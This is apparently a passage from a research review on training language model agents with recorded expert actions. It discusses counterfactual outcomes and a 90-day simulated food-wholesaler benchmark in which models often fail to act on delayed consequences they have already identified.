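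Observing the outcomes of alternative actions seems important. When the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, training on those explanations lowered its shopping success from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such explanations can contain invented facts. In another comparison, the model was trained to prefer the expert's action over the alternatives, again without seeing outcomes. Its success rate reached 53.1% before training became unstable, so part of the benefit may come from contrasting good actions with worse ones.

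Each alternative action is a small experiment in which the learner chooses an action at an observation taken from the recordings and sees what it causes. The result doesn't directly show which part of the observation the expert was responding to, and the tests measured task success, not reliance on nuisance variables. The learner also sees only immediate results, and some actions cause harm that appears weeks later.

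### Consequences that arrive late

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) have a language model run a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. If the model delivers too little to a restaurant, that restaurant may order less in the following weeks. The model can prevent this by buying emergency stock at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

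Researchers trained an open model to copy 65,235 tool calls from the 44 most profitable runs by stronger models. Its loss on held-out data fell from 0.499 to 0.273. They then had it take over 24 saved businesses on day 60. It stopped early in 17 of them, and it never earned more than the model that originally ran the business.

The recordings contained the stronger models' actions but not the private reasoning they used to keep track of the business, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this omission caused the clone's poor results. However, 15 of the 17 early endings came from malformed or forbidden tool calls, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the clone had learned what its decisions cause.

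The stronger models often failed to act on causes they had identified. In 323 runs by nine models, short deliveries reduced later orders. The model wrote in 69 of these runs that its own short deliveries were behind the falling orders, but it then extended emergency cover to every customer within three days in only 12 of the 69. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs and did not act on it within three days in any of them.
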